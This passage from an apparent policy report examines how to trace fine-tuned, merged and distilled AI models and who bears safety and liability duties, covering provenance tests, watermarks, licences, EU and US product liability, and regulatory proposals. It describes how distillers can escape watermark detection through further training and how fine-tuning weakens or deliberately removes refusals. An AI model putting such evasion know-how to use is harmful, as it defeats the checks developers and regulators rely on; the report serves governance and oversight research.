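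Nikolić and colleagues mostly assume that the suspect model's developer hasn't tried to defeat the test, and *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption for another output-based method. The assumption is reasonable for a modifier who simply didn't fill in a field, but less so for a company that is hiding its model's origins.

Another approach uses the order of the original training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern for A's order. If a suspect model shows the pattern, chance can't plausibly explain it. The researchers tested more than 40 derivatives, including some made by averaging fine-tunes, and got p-values of about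 10^-8 or less for all but six. The three weakest results came from models whose performance had deteriorated badly, so someone who modifies a model enough to escape the test may end up with a much worse model.

The same test exposed a mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. According to its documentation, the model was trained on data with duplicates removed, but the test strongly suggests that the developer used the version with duplicates.

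But the tester has to know the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

### Finding a teacher's watermark in its student

Distillation needs a different kind of test because the student has none of the teacher's weights. If the teacher's developer puts a statistical watermark in the teacher's text, the developer may be able to detect traces of it in the student's text.

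*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) explains how one common type of watermark works. A secret key and the last few tokens of the text determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The software picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Likely tokens are still chosen more often, but when two tokens are equally likely, the one with the higher R ranks higher. Averaged over possible keys, each token appears exactly as often as it would without the watermark.

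To check a text, the developer recalculates R for every token and adds up

score = sum of −log(1 − R) over all tokens

If the text has no watermark, each token adds 1 to the score on average, so 500 tokens should score about 500. A much higher score indicates a watermark. Watermarks are harder to detect in predictable text, because the key makes no difference when the model has only one sensible next token.

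A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the choices the watermark favours. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) detect this preference with a small separate model. They calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect model's text more likely, then do the same for text the teacher wrote with its real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that unrelated models have in common, they rank the keys by how closely their weight changes match the suspect's. If the suspect was not trained on the watermarked text, the real key has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

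At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this method detected 79% of 1,200 student models when the watermark used the shortest window of preceding text and 45% when it used the longest. An older method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Many of the students it missed had failed to learn the intended math from the teacher.

The test could be much weaker against a real company's model. In a separate experiment, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples had a watermark. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used a dozen American models. If each supplied an equal share of the training text, no single developer's watermark would be in more than about 8% of it. But the experiment used only 1,900 examples in total, and a larger collection might leave a clearer trace.

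Detection also depends on the prompts. The test easily caught students on math problems, but the same students were almost undetectable when it used programming prompts or general conversation. Chang and colleagues found that the watermark remained detectable after further reinforcement learning or mild compression, but further supervised training often hid it. After training on general reasoning examples, the test flagged only 3% of students even at a 5% false-positive rate, which is no better than chance. A test that used the weights and the original training examples still found 92% of them. A distiller that keeps the student's weights private and trains the student a little more could therefore escape detection.

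Some developers have started using watermarks for other reasons. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026 watermark their text, as part of a commitment under an EU transparency code. New Atlas' *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* reports that Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, including through its API, and uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on 50 student models for each window length and detected between 78% and 100% of them at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Anthropic introduced the watermark too late to help trace the distillation campaigns it dates to July 2026 and earlier.

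A cruder alternative is to plant an odd claim in the teacher's answers. One experiment in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) used the claim that the student's teacher was a Canada goose. As few as five questions could usually reveal whether a student had trained on the altered answers. However, a planted sentence is easier to notice and delete than a statistical pattern.

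The table compares the tests. "Unclear" means that the results described here don't settle the question.

| Test | What the tester needs | After further training | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of units (Zhu and colleagues) | Both models' weights | Works, even after 750 billion tokens | Should work, because averaging keeps the order | Does not detect it |
| Agreement on next tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from both models and from controls | Usually works | Unclear | Unclear |
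| Order of training data (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The original developer's data order and the suspect's answers | Usually works | Works on averaged fine-tunes | Unclear |
| Watermark (Chang and colleagues) | The teacher's secret key and the suspect's answers | Survives reinforcement learning, but supervised training can hide it | Unclear | Often works if most of the training text had the watermark |

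### Whether hubs should have more duties

One argument for giving hubs more duties is that they have a derivative's weights, page and download count, while the modifier may be an anonymous hobbyist and the original developer may not know that the derivative exists. Hubs can also reach thousands of modifiers at once. With good lineage records, a hub could warn everyone who had built on a flawed parent model, as well as people viewing the derivatives' pages.

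The usual reply is that a host can't assess millions of models, which is true for dangerous capabilities. No hub could repeat OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss for every upload, and its staff may not have the expertise to do it for even one.

The reply is less convincing about simpler checks. Cao and colleagues measured refusals with 288 harmful requests. Suppose a hub sent these to all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and each was an 8-billion-parameter language model that gave 500-token answers. Generating the answers would take about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or around 3,000 hours on one chip at the speed assumed earlier, and cost $6,000 at $2 an hour. The real cost would be far higher, because chips generate text inefficiently and the hub would also have to load every model and have the answers judged. But even a hundred times that estimate would be $600,000 for the entire site. The hub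 could reduce the cost by testing only language models that reach a certain number of downloads.

Interpreting the results would be harder than paying for the test. Pre-trained models often don't refuse harmful requests, and researchers have good reasons to study models without refusals, so the hub would do better to publish each model's result next to its parent's than to remove every model that scored badly. C could then see, before merging B's model, that it complied with many more harmful requests than A's original.

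A hub could easily require uploaders to name a model's parents, since the metadata field for this already exists, and it could check their answers against the weights. The checks should take little compute, as Li and colleagues' evaluation of 176 language models took about eight GPU-hours. A hub would probably want a person to review apparent false declarations, because even a very accurate test would produce some false alarms across so many models. A malicious uploader could disguise a model's weights, but most people who modify models have no reason to.

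Stricter duties for hubs could cause legal and practical problems. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers hosting services in general, requires hosts to let people report illegal content but rules out a general obligation to monitor what users upload. A law that made hubs test every model might conflict with the Act, while one that required a field listing each model's parent models probably would not. Hubs that feared liability might also remove useful research models.

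A hub that made publishing difficult would also lose some uploaders to less careful sites, as happened after Civitai's ban, and would lose its record of their models. This is a reason to start with duties that take an honest uploader a few minutes, such as naming the parent models and stating whether anyone has tested the new version. Even these duties would not apply to a company like D if it offered its student model only through its own API.

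## Licences, contracts and liability for harm

An original developer can use the license for its weights or the contract for its service to set conditions for anyone who modifies its model, without waiting for a law. So far, developers have mostly used these terms to protect their revenue and reputation. Liability law, rather than these terms, determines who compensates someone injured by a derivative.

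### What licenses and service terms require

Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone change, sell and redistribute a model if they keep the copyright and license notices. Google released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro has an MIT license, and Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B but a more restrictive license for its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.

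Earlier Gemma models have stricter terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibit certain uses, and anyone who passes on a derivative must impose the same prohibitions on the next recipient and mark the files they changed. If a modifier breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the modifier must then delete every copy. The terms define derivatives to include models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, so they cover distilled models as well as fine-tuned ones.

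Meta prohibited people from training other models on the outputs of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says it has allowed this since Llama 3.1, with attribution. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama or its outputs must begin the model's name with "Llama". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that Meta's terms have withheld the multimodal Llama 4 models from developers based in the EU, and that the Open Source Initiative does not consider Llama licenses open source.

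Some newer licenses aim to collect money from large businesses. The license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets people fine-tune and merge the model freely. But a company that sells access to running or fine-tuning models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning $19 million entirely from such sales would owe nothing, while a large cloud company that had just begun offering Kimi K3 would need an agreement.

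Closed services restrict distillation by contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit customers from extracting outputs automatically or using them to develop competing models. Its business agreement has a similar ban, with some exceptions.

| Terms | Modifying the weights | Training another model on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | Allowed if notices are kept | Not restricted |
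| Gemma terms (earlier models) | Allowed, but use restrictions pass to the next user | Allowed, but a similar student counts as a derivative |
| Llama 4 license | Allowed, with "Llama" at the start of the new name | Allowed, with the same naming rule |
| Kimi K3 license | Allowed, but large hosting businesses need an agreement | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's service terms | Customers do not receive the weights | Banned if the new model competes with OpenAI |

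Neither the Kimi K3 license nor the Gemma terms require a modifier to test a new model or tell the original developer about it. If firm D broke E's ban on distillation by training on E's answers, E could close D's account or sue, but it would have no right to inspect the student model. E's contract also wouldn't normally bind a company that bought the answers from someone else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

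### How often license terms survive

A model's direct derivatives usually keep its license label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a change in 15% of the parent-child pairs it compared on Hugging Face. Most changes followed a broad pattern from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. When the Gemma license changed, for example, the new license was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have none of Gemma's use restrictions. The researchers suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

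A licence label can be wrong even when the model's ancestry is obvious. The page for FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists Apache 2.0, but *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) treats Meta's licence as applying too, because the model derives from Llama. Someone like C who relied on the label could merge the model without knowing that Meta's conditions applied.

Far fewer licence restrictions survive when a developer builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of models with those of about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases, developers had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Licences written specifically for AI, which often prohibit certain uses, survived in only 0.4% of cases.

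In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), the same team, Jewitt, Li and colleagues, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They found that permissive licenses survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time, while every category with heavier obligations survived less than 7% of the time. AI-specific licenses survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the coding model StarCoder and declared a license, 314 had dropped its AI-specific terms.

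These figures probably overstate the number of violations, because the studies compared licence labels, and a developer can put its own code under MIT while including the model's terms in a separate file. But *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked for the copyright notices and found that only 121 of 2,104 links from model to application had kept the model's notice. If developers often overlook a condthat takes one line of text to meet, they are unlikely to pass on a list of prohibited uses reliably.

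Enforcement is also expensive. Jewitt and colleagues warn rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". The original developer still has to find the derivative, identify the uploader and decide whether a lawsuit is worthwhile, which it rarely would be against a hobbyist.

### Contracts with commercial licensees

A developer has more leverage over a company that negotiates a license with it. Orrick suggests that contracts require the licensee to:

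- report modifications promptly and supply enough documentation for the developer to meet its duties under the AI Act
- allow audits
- pay the cost of updating the developer's regulatory disclosures
- indemnify the developer, meaning reimburse it, for fines caused by the licensee's breach
- accept limits on the kinds of modification it may make.

The contract can also state that a licensee who releases the modified model under its own name becomes the provider. That would help settle disputes between the two companies, but it wouldn't bind the European Commission.

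These clauses are risky for a developer that wants the AI Act's open-source exemption. The text the European Commission quotes requires a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and it requires the weights and certain other information to be public. If firm A limits modification, it could therefore lose the exemption and have to prepare the technical documentation that the exemption waives. Mandatory reports and audits might have the same effect, although the guidelines leave this unclear. The Kimi K3 license probably wouldn't qualify either, since it requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement before they can use the model commercially.

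Orrick notes that the Commission accepts reasonable, safety-oriented limits on uses of a model that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A could probably prohibit use in weapons development. It is less clear whether A could forbid people to remove the model's refusals, because that restricts modification rather than a particular use.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a manufacturer

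Injured people have separate rights under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). They have to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but the EU corrected it in May.

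Under the directive, software counts as a product, even if a company supplies it for free as part of its business. Hacker and Holweg read this to include AI models. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It doesn't cover defamation, discrimination or a company's lost profits.

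A modifier becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially. Product-safety rules determine what is substantial. If they set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
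2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Firm B's fine-tune could meet the second condition if it weakened the model's refusals. The first condition is harder to apply. If A had predicted in its risk assessment that fine-tuning would weaken refusals, B could argue that its change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. A careful assessment by A could then make it harder to hold B responsible.

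The meaning of "control" is also uncertain for open-weight models. A modification is within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer authorizes or consents to it, and an open license permits modification in general terms. If that counts as authorization, B doesn't become a manufacturer by modifying the model, and A can't escape liability by showing that B's modification introduced the defect. A court might instead require A to have approved the particular change. That seems the better reading, since otherwise A would be responsible for the work of people it had never dealt with. B might also be a manufacturer under the general definition, which includes anyone who develops a product or markets it under their own name.

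The original manufacturer remains liable for defects that existed when it released the product, but has a defense if the defect probably arose later, outside its control. A modifier has a defense if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. Separating the parts works well for a car with new brakes and an old engine, but fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and there may be no separate part responsible for refusals. Hacker and Holweg would hold only the modifier liable if the original model doesn't produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate. If both the manufacturer and the modifier contributed to the harm, the victim could claim the full amount from either.

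The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects C, but not a company that releases free weights to promote its paid services.

Victims' rights may at first differ between EU countries. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known progress. Directives generally bind private companies only through national law, so victims in a country that misses the December 9 deadline may have to rely on older rules.

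For harms outside the directive, victims depend on national tort law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that was meant to make fault easier to prove. Hacker and Holweg still expect courts to hold modifiers to a duty of care. They cite a 2013 German judgment that Google had to act once it learned that its search box was suggesting defamatory phrases.

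### Whether the new provider should also be the new manufacturer

Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model under the AI Act should also count as its manufacturer under the directive, and vice versa. The directive uses the definition of a substantial modification in product-safety rules, where one exists. The EU's general rules for consumer products contain a definition, but Hacker and Holweg consider the AI Act a more specific product-safety law whose definition should prevail. Modifiers would then need to apply only one test.

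One objection is that the two laws have different purposes. The Act defines substantial modification for AI systems, while the Commission applies its own test of significant change and the one-third compute criterion to models. B is far below that compute threshold. If the two roles had to match, B would probably not be a manufacturer, even if its fine-tune had removed a refusal and someone had been hurt as a result. The directive's test is based on hazards and would be more likely to cover B.

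Hacker and Holweg largely avoid this problem because their preferred test for substantial modification considers risk as well as compute. But the Commission hasn't adopted that test, and as long as it relies mainly on compute, matching the two roles could leave some victims without a claim against the company that made the model dangerous.

### Dividing fault in the United States

Hacker and Holweg note that general tort and product liability law, most of it state law, applies to AI in the United States. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A court might ask whether B had repeated A's refusal tests after fine-tuning, since the risk is well documented and the tests take few resources to run.

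The original developer could be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable misuse. Hacker and Holweg cite *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, a 1995 Ohio case in which the court said that such a failure can be a design defect. The developer could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable that modifying the model might remove its refusals. But it could argue that manufacturers generally aren't liable for defects caused by someone else's substantial alterations, and that nobody knows how to make refusals permanent.

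*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the related question of whether a company can be liable for supplying technology for someone else's AI product. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies and Google, which she alleged had supplied a component. The ruling didn't decide whether either company was at fault, and the case didn't involve someone modifying a publicly released model.

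How much a victim recovers can depend on state law. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and finds C 70% at fault and A 30%. If C has no money, the victim gets $300,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. In a state that lets victims collect everything from any liable defendant, A may have to pay the full $1 million.

### An injury caused by C's merge

Suppose a retailer builds C's merged model into a shopping assistant and launches it in 2027 in an EU country that has implemented the directive. A customer asks the assistant how to clear a drain. She follows its instructions to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting gas injures her. A's original model would have produced a warning not to mix them.

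The customer's best claim is against the retailer, which is the manufacturer of the assistant and is liable for a defective component it chose to include. She doesn't need to explain how the merge went wrong, because a court presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The licence disclaimers don't affect her claim because, under the directive, contracts can't limit a victim's rights.

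The retailer may be unable to recover the money from anyone else. C is probably exempt from the directive, and a negligence claim against C would be worth little because C is a hobbyist with no money. Where national law allows it, A and B may be able to rely on their disclaimers against the retailer, which is another business. The retailer therefore has a strong financial reason to test C's model before using it.

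A could defend itself by showing that its original model gives a safe answer to the customer's question. She might argue that the original was defective anyway, because its safeguards were so easy to lose. A couldn't plausibly claim that this weakness was impossible to discover, since researchers reported it in 2023. But a court might decide that people aren't entitled to expect safeguards that survive modification when no developer can reliably provide them.

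The case against B depends on whether B's model gives the same dangerous answer. If it does, B may have supplied the defect, although a court would have to decide whether a model averaged into another one is still a component of it. If neither of the models C merged gives that answer, the merge probably caused the defect, and only C and the retailer are responsible for that.

If the customer had downloaded C's model and run it herself, no retailer would have to compensate her. She would probably receive nothing unless she could show that A's or B's model was defective. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody can be held liable, but doesn't require them to.

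## Proposals for dividing safety duties between developers and modifiers

Modifiers often know too little about the original model, and its developers can't see most of the changes others make. Proposals for dividing safety duties differ mainly in how they deal with these gaps in knowledge.

### Three policies for the risks of modification

Williams and colleagues, who focus on the EU and the UK, compare three policies:

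| Policy | Possible duties | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Register, update the model card, test the new model, restore lost safeguards, report incidents | Affects thousands of firms and individuals, who may know too little about the original model to find the risks |
| Regulate original developers | Test likely modifications, leave a safety margin for them, vet customers, restrict or monitor fine-tuning, share information | Regulators can't act against the modifier, and many of the duties are impractical for open-weight models |
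| Rely on voluntary guidance and tort law | Follow recommended practice, pay damages for careless harm | May give firms too little reason to reduce risk, and victims may struggle to prove fault |

Original developers are easier to regulate because there are few of them and most are well funded. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that the developer of a coding model can fix a problem at its source more cheaply than a thousand firms can fix it separately. This argument is persuasive when the flaw is in the original model. When fine-tuning causes the problem, somebody still has to test the fine-tuned model, however carefully the original developer tested its own.

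Holding the original developer responsible for other people's changes might lead it to forbid modification altogether. A rule that applied only to original developers would have a loophole, because a company barred from training on certain dangerous data could have a subsidiary fine-tune the model on it. Williams and colleagues suggest closing the loophole by regulating whoever has economic control over the work.

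They recommend combining the policies in stages:

1. Governments issue voluntary guidance now. A modifier who suspects that a change has raised the risk would assess it, perhaps with the original developer, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable.
2. When governments regulate original developers, they require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and to add safeguards where feasible.
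3. Governments monitor harm from modified models, and regulate a small group of modifiers if the guidance and the duties on original developers prove insufficient.

Waiting for evidence of harm makes more sense for common, limited harms than for rare, catastrophic ones. This approach also requires knowing which models caused the harm, and Williams and colleagues themselves found that journalists rarely report whether someone had modified a model. Monitoring would work better if incident reports had to name the model and its parent models.

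### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

Williams and colleagues want a test for deciding which modifiers should have safety duties. It should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. Every simple measure they consider fails in some way. A firm's revenue is easy to measure but is a poor guide to risk. A compute threshold misses the removal of safeguards when this takes little compute, and a firm can stop training just below the threshold. A rule about fine-tuning on dangerous biological data would have to distinguish that data from ordinary biology. The modified model's capabilities are a better guide to some risks, but the modifier can measure them only after making the change.

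Their tentative solution combines three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. Does the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would have duties if the answers to question 1 and at least one other question are yes. It would have to register with the authorities, describe its changes, and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken measures to reduce it, such as adding safeguards or restricting where the model runs. This can be less work than a full assessment. If A has published a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough for a given use, B may only need to show that the argument still holds.

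The word "knowingly" gives modifiers a reason not to test their models. If B fine-tunes A's model on customer-service transcripts and unknowingly weakens its refusals, B has to register only once it checks them and finds the problem. A careless firm could have fewer duties than a careful one, unless regulators decide that the published research on fine-tuning with harmless data gives every modifier a reason to suspect a problem.

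That would make almost every modifier register. The original developer's warnings could have the same effect, because Williams and colleagues treat an explicit warning as a possible reason to believe that a change is risky. The developer could shift duties onto all of its modifiers just by stating in its model card that any fine-tuning might make the model dangerous. Warnings would have to be specific for this part of the test to work.

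Williams and colleagues also suggest exempting modifiers when the original developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is the kind of evidence this would require. One expensive test by the original developer could then spare thousands of modifiers from repeating it. The exemption should probably expire, because better data and tools can make an old test unreliable. It also shouldn't cover a modifier who adds substantial new capabilities.

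The condition that the rules must already cover the original model could exclude a modifier that did most of the training. If the rules applied from 10^25 FLOP, for example, they would probably not cover Kimi K2.5. Cursor would then have no duties as a modifier when it built Composer 2.5, and regulators would have to treat it as a developer instead. Hacker and Holweg describe a rule for such cases in the European Commission's consultation draft, under which a modifier would also become the provider if its training brought the combined total above 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They approve of this rule because it stops companies from avoiding the strictest duties by dividing the training among themselves. The final one-third criterion doesn't include this rule.

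### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and food

Regulators in other industries already set rules for companies that change or copy another company's product. Williams and colleagues describe how the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original, for example that it has the same active ingredient and strength. In the EU and UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator but needs approval for major ones.

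Requiring a fine-tuned model to match its parent would be a sensible standard for refusals, which the modifier had no reason to change. It wouldn't work for skills the modifier added on purpose, because a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its parent in those.

Aircraft rules fit those changes better. A company fitting new wingtips to an approved aircraft must test how they affect the whole aircraft and obtain a supplemental type certificate. A very extensive redesign may require an entirely new certificate. By analogy, a security firm that fine-tunes A's model would test the complete model, including abilities it didn't mean to change.

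In both comparisons, a regulator approved the original product, so there is an agreed standard to compare the new version with, but no regulator approved A's model. Aircraft modifiers are also much easier to find than hobbyists with a downloaded model.

Food law may offer a more practical approach for C. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and whom they supplied it to. C could easily record the two models it merged, but couldn't identify everyone who downloaded the merged model. A hub could notify anyone who uploads a later derivative that names C's model as a parent.

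### A compute threshold combined with a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's one-third threshold but add a second way to become a provider:

new provider if compute used > ⅓ × original compute, **or** if a scan finds a major new or increased risk

The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list how a product could fail and rank the failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. The modifier would consider how its changes could affect everyone involved, including people who never use the model. For example, a firm that fine-tuned a model on news reports about crime should notice that the model might falsely accuse a real person. The firm would then become a provider even if it had used very little compute.

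Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tune as a substantial modification unless thorough tests showed otherwise, which they think would overburden small modifiers. The other would use compute alone, which would miss small changes with large effects. Their combined test treats changing a model's weights to bypass its safeguards, including deliberately removing refusals, as a substantial modification regardless of compute.

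They also propose replacing the all-or-nothing status of provider with two sets of duties. A firm that substantially modifies a model would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. A firm that makes a minor change would run the scan, document its work and remain liable for harm, but wouldn't have to test the model before release.

A firm like B could complete the scan honestly, miss weakened refusals and be excused from the test that would have found them. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that small fine-tunes can have unexpected effects, but they expect that well-curated industrial data usually won't raise major concerns, and B's transcripts would look equally harmless. The scan would be safer if it always included a short test of refusals.

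They do recommend a suitable test elsewhere in their proposal, in which the modifier runs the same tests on the original and modified models and analyzes the differences. To make this possible for closed models too, they propose a voluntary repository of unmodified originals. If a derivative caused harm and the developer hadn't deposited the original, the law would presume that the original was at fault. The developer could rebut this by giving evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The presumption would need new legislation.

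A separate voluntary register would record the main features of modified models. It would help investigators trace a derivative, but the firms most likely to register are probably those that already document their work.

Hacker and Holweg would require small firms only to run the scan, follow established codes of conduct and write documentation from templates. They would leave these firms' liability unchanged, because an injury is just as serious when a small company causes it.

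### Sharing duties along the chain

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) recommends distributing responsibility among several parties, since no single company controls an open model after release. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, worked out how this might look after a workshop with GitHub. They list fifteen measures and name the parties best placed to carry out each one:

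| Measure | Main responsibility | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for safety and misuse | Original developer | Modifiers and application developers |
| Guidance and tools for later users | Original developer | Modifiers |
| Safeguards for a particular use | Modifiers and application developers | None named |
| Moderation of uploaded models | Hosting services | None named |

This is more realistic than expecting A to do everything, but a "supporting role" is a vague duty. B could assume that A's tests were enough, while A assumed that B would repeat them. Srikumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that responsibilities can go unmet in this way.

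*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards can pass on information but can't settle who is responsible for what. If developer A writes in its model card that modifiers should test their models, modifier B still has no obligation to do so unless a law or contract creates one.

Some of the 2026 proposals focus instead on the original developer's decision to release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends up-to-date risk assessments and staged release because license terms are hard to enforce later, citing the alleged military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI, propose that developers of open-weight models act at lower levels of dangerous capability than developers of closed models, because open-weight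 developers can't add controls after release.

Both approaches give the duty to the party that can still prevent the release. A larger safety margin could cover much of what a modifier might do, but the developer would have to guess how large to make it. Neither approach gets anyone to test the modified model.

### High-risk products and planned changes

A company that builds a derivative into a product may have separate duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, deals with products that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers must assess these products before sale. Anyone who later makes a substantial modification becomes the new provider and must assess the product again. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't foresee it in the first assessment and it either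 changes the product's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act.

CERRE wants the EU's AI Office to explain this test with criteria and lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical software does. The criteria could include new functions that create risks, or significant changes in accuracy, bias or robustness. CERRE mentions fine-tuning, distillation and replacing safeguards as changes that might matter.

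If a vendor assessed an employer's hiring tool with A's model inside and then replaces that model with C's merge, the vendor may have to assess the tool again unless the original assessment allowed for such a replacement. Reassessment is a promising way to catch a bad derivative, because the vendor is an identifiable business and can test the model in its actual use. But the requirement applies only to high-risk products, and an assessment of a hiring tool is unlikely to test whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

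CERRE also suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have together become substantial. A similar check would help when one firm makes several modifications that each fall below the one-third threshold. It would be harder to apply when different firms make the modifications, because the Act doesn't seem to require modifiers to notify the original provider. CERRE recommends that the AI Office clarify who should inform whom.

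CERRE gives an example of a risk that arises only from combining AI systems, which resembles the problem with merging models. One AI system in a hospital scores patients' risks before surgery, and a second uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested with the old scores and may now work less well. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. CERRE asks how to assign responsibility for such risks but doesn't offer a complete answer.

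### The proposals applied to B, C and D

The table assumes that the rules cover A's and E's models. It shows who would have to assess each derivative.

| Proposal | B's fine-tune | C's merge | D's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: duties for selected modifiers | B, but only if it knows about the lost refusals or has reason to suspect a serious risk | Unclear, because the proposal doesn't deal with merging | Probably nobody, because D changed a small public model that the rules don't cover |
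| Hacker and Holweg: compute and consequences | B does a scan, and tests the model only if the scan finds a major risk | Unclear, because merging isn't among the changes they classify | D, as the provider of a new model |
| Srikumar and colleagues: shared duties | A for general tests, B for its intended use | C for any intended use, and the hub for moderation | D, if it releases the weights |
| CERRE: high-risk products | Whoever uses the model in such a product | Whoever uses the model in such a product | Whoever uses the model in such a product |

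C's merge is the hardest case. C has no training data to examine, so C would have little to base a scan of consequences on. C may not know of any problem with B's model and, as a hobbyist, probably can't run tests for dangerous biology. But C could compare the merge's refusals with those of its parent models.

The measured decline in safety would depend on the baseline. Suppose A's model complies with 2% of harmful requests, B's with 12% and C's merge with 20%. The merge is only 8 points worse than B's model, but 18 points worse than A's. If every modifier compared its model only with its immediate parent, a long chain of modifications could remove most refusals without any single step looking serious. C should therefore also use A's original as a baseline, which it could identify through a hub with complete lineage records.

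The proposals differ most clearly on D. Williams and colleagues cover only those who modify another party's model. D didn't modify E's, so their proposal leaves D out. Hacker and Holweg generally treat a distilled model as new, so D would have a provider's duties even though it used little compute. This is more sensible than letting D avoid those duties by starting from public weights.

It still might not require D to test for severe risks, because that duty applies only to the systemic-risk class. Hacker and Holweg argue that, for identifying general-purpose models, a student distilled from a model above the compute threshold should be presumed to have the necessary capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise. Applied to the systemic-risk threshold, the same presumption would cover D, because E used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. D could try to rebut it by testing the student, which would produce the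 missing evidence even if the rebuttal failed. The presumption would be too broad for a student trained on a few hundred answers about customer service.

D could run some tests without E's cooperation. For example, it could compare the student with the public model the student was trained from, to see how much capability the training added and whether it weakened refusals. D would still lack E's knowledge of the teacher's hidden faults.

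These proposals generally leave the cost of a safety duty with whoever holds it. Hacker and Holweg would let a modifier recover damages from the original developer if the original model caused the harm, but damages don't fund testing before harm occurs. Srikumar and colleagues note that even enforcing licenses may require new funding.

### Small firms, open release, borders and anonymous uploaders

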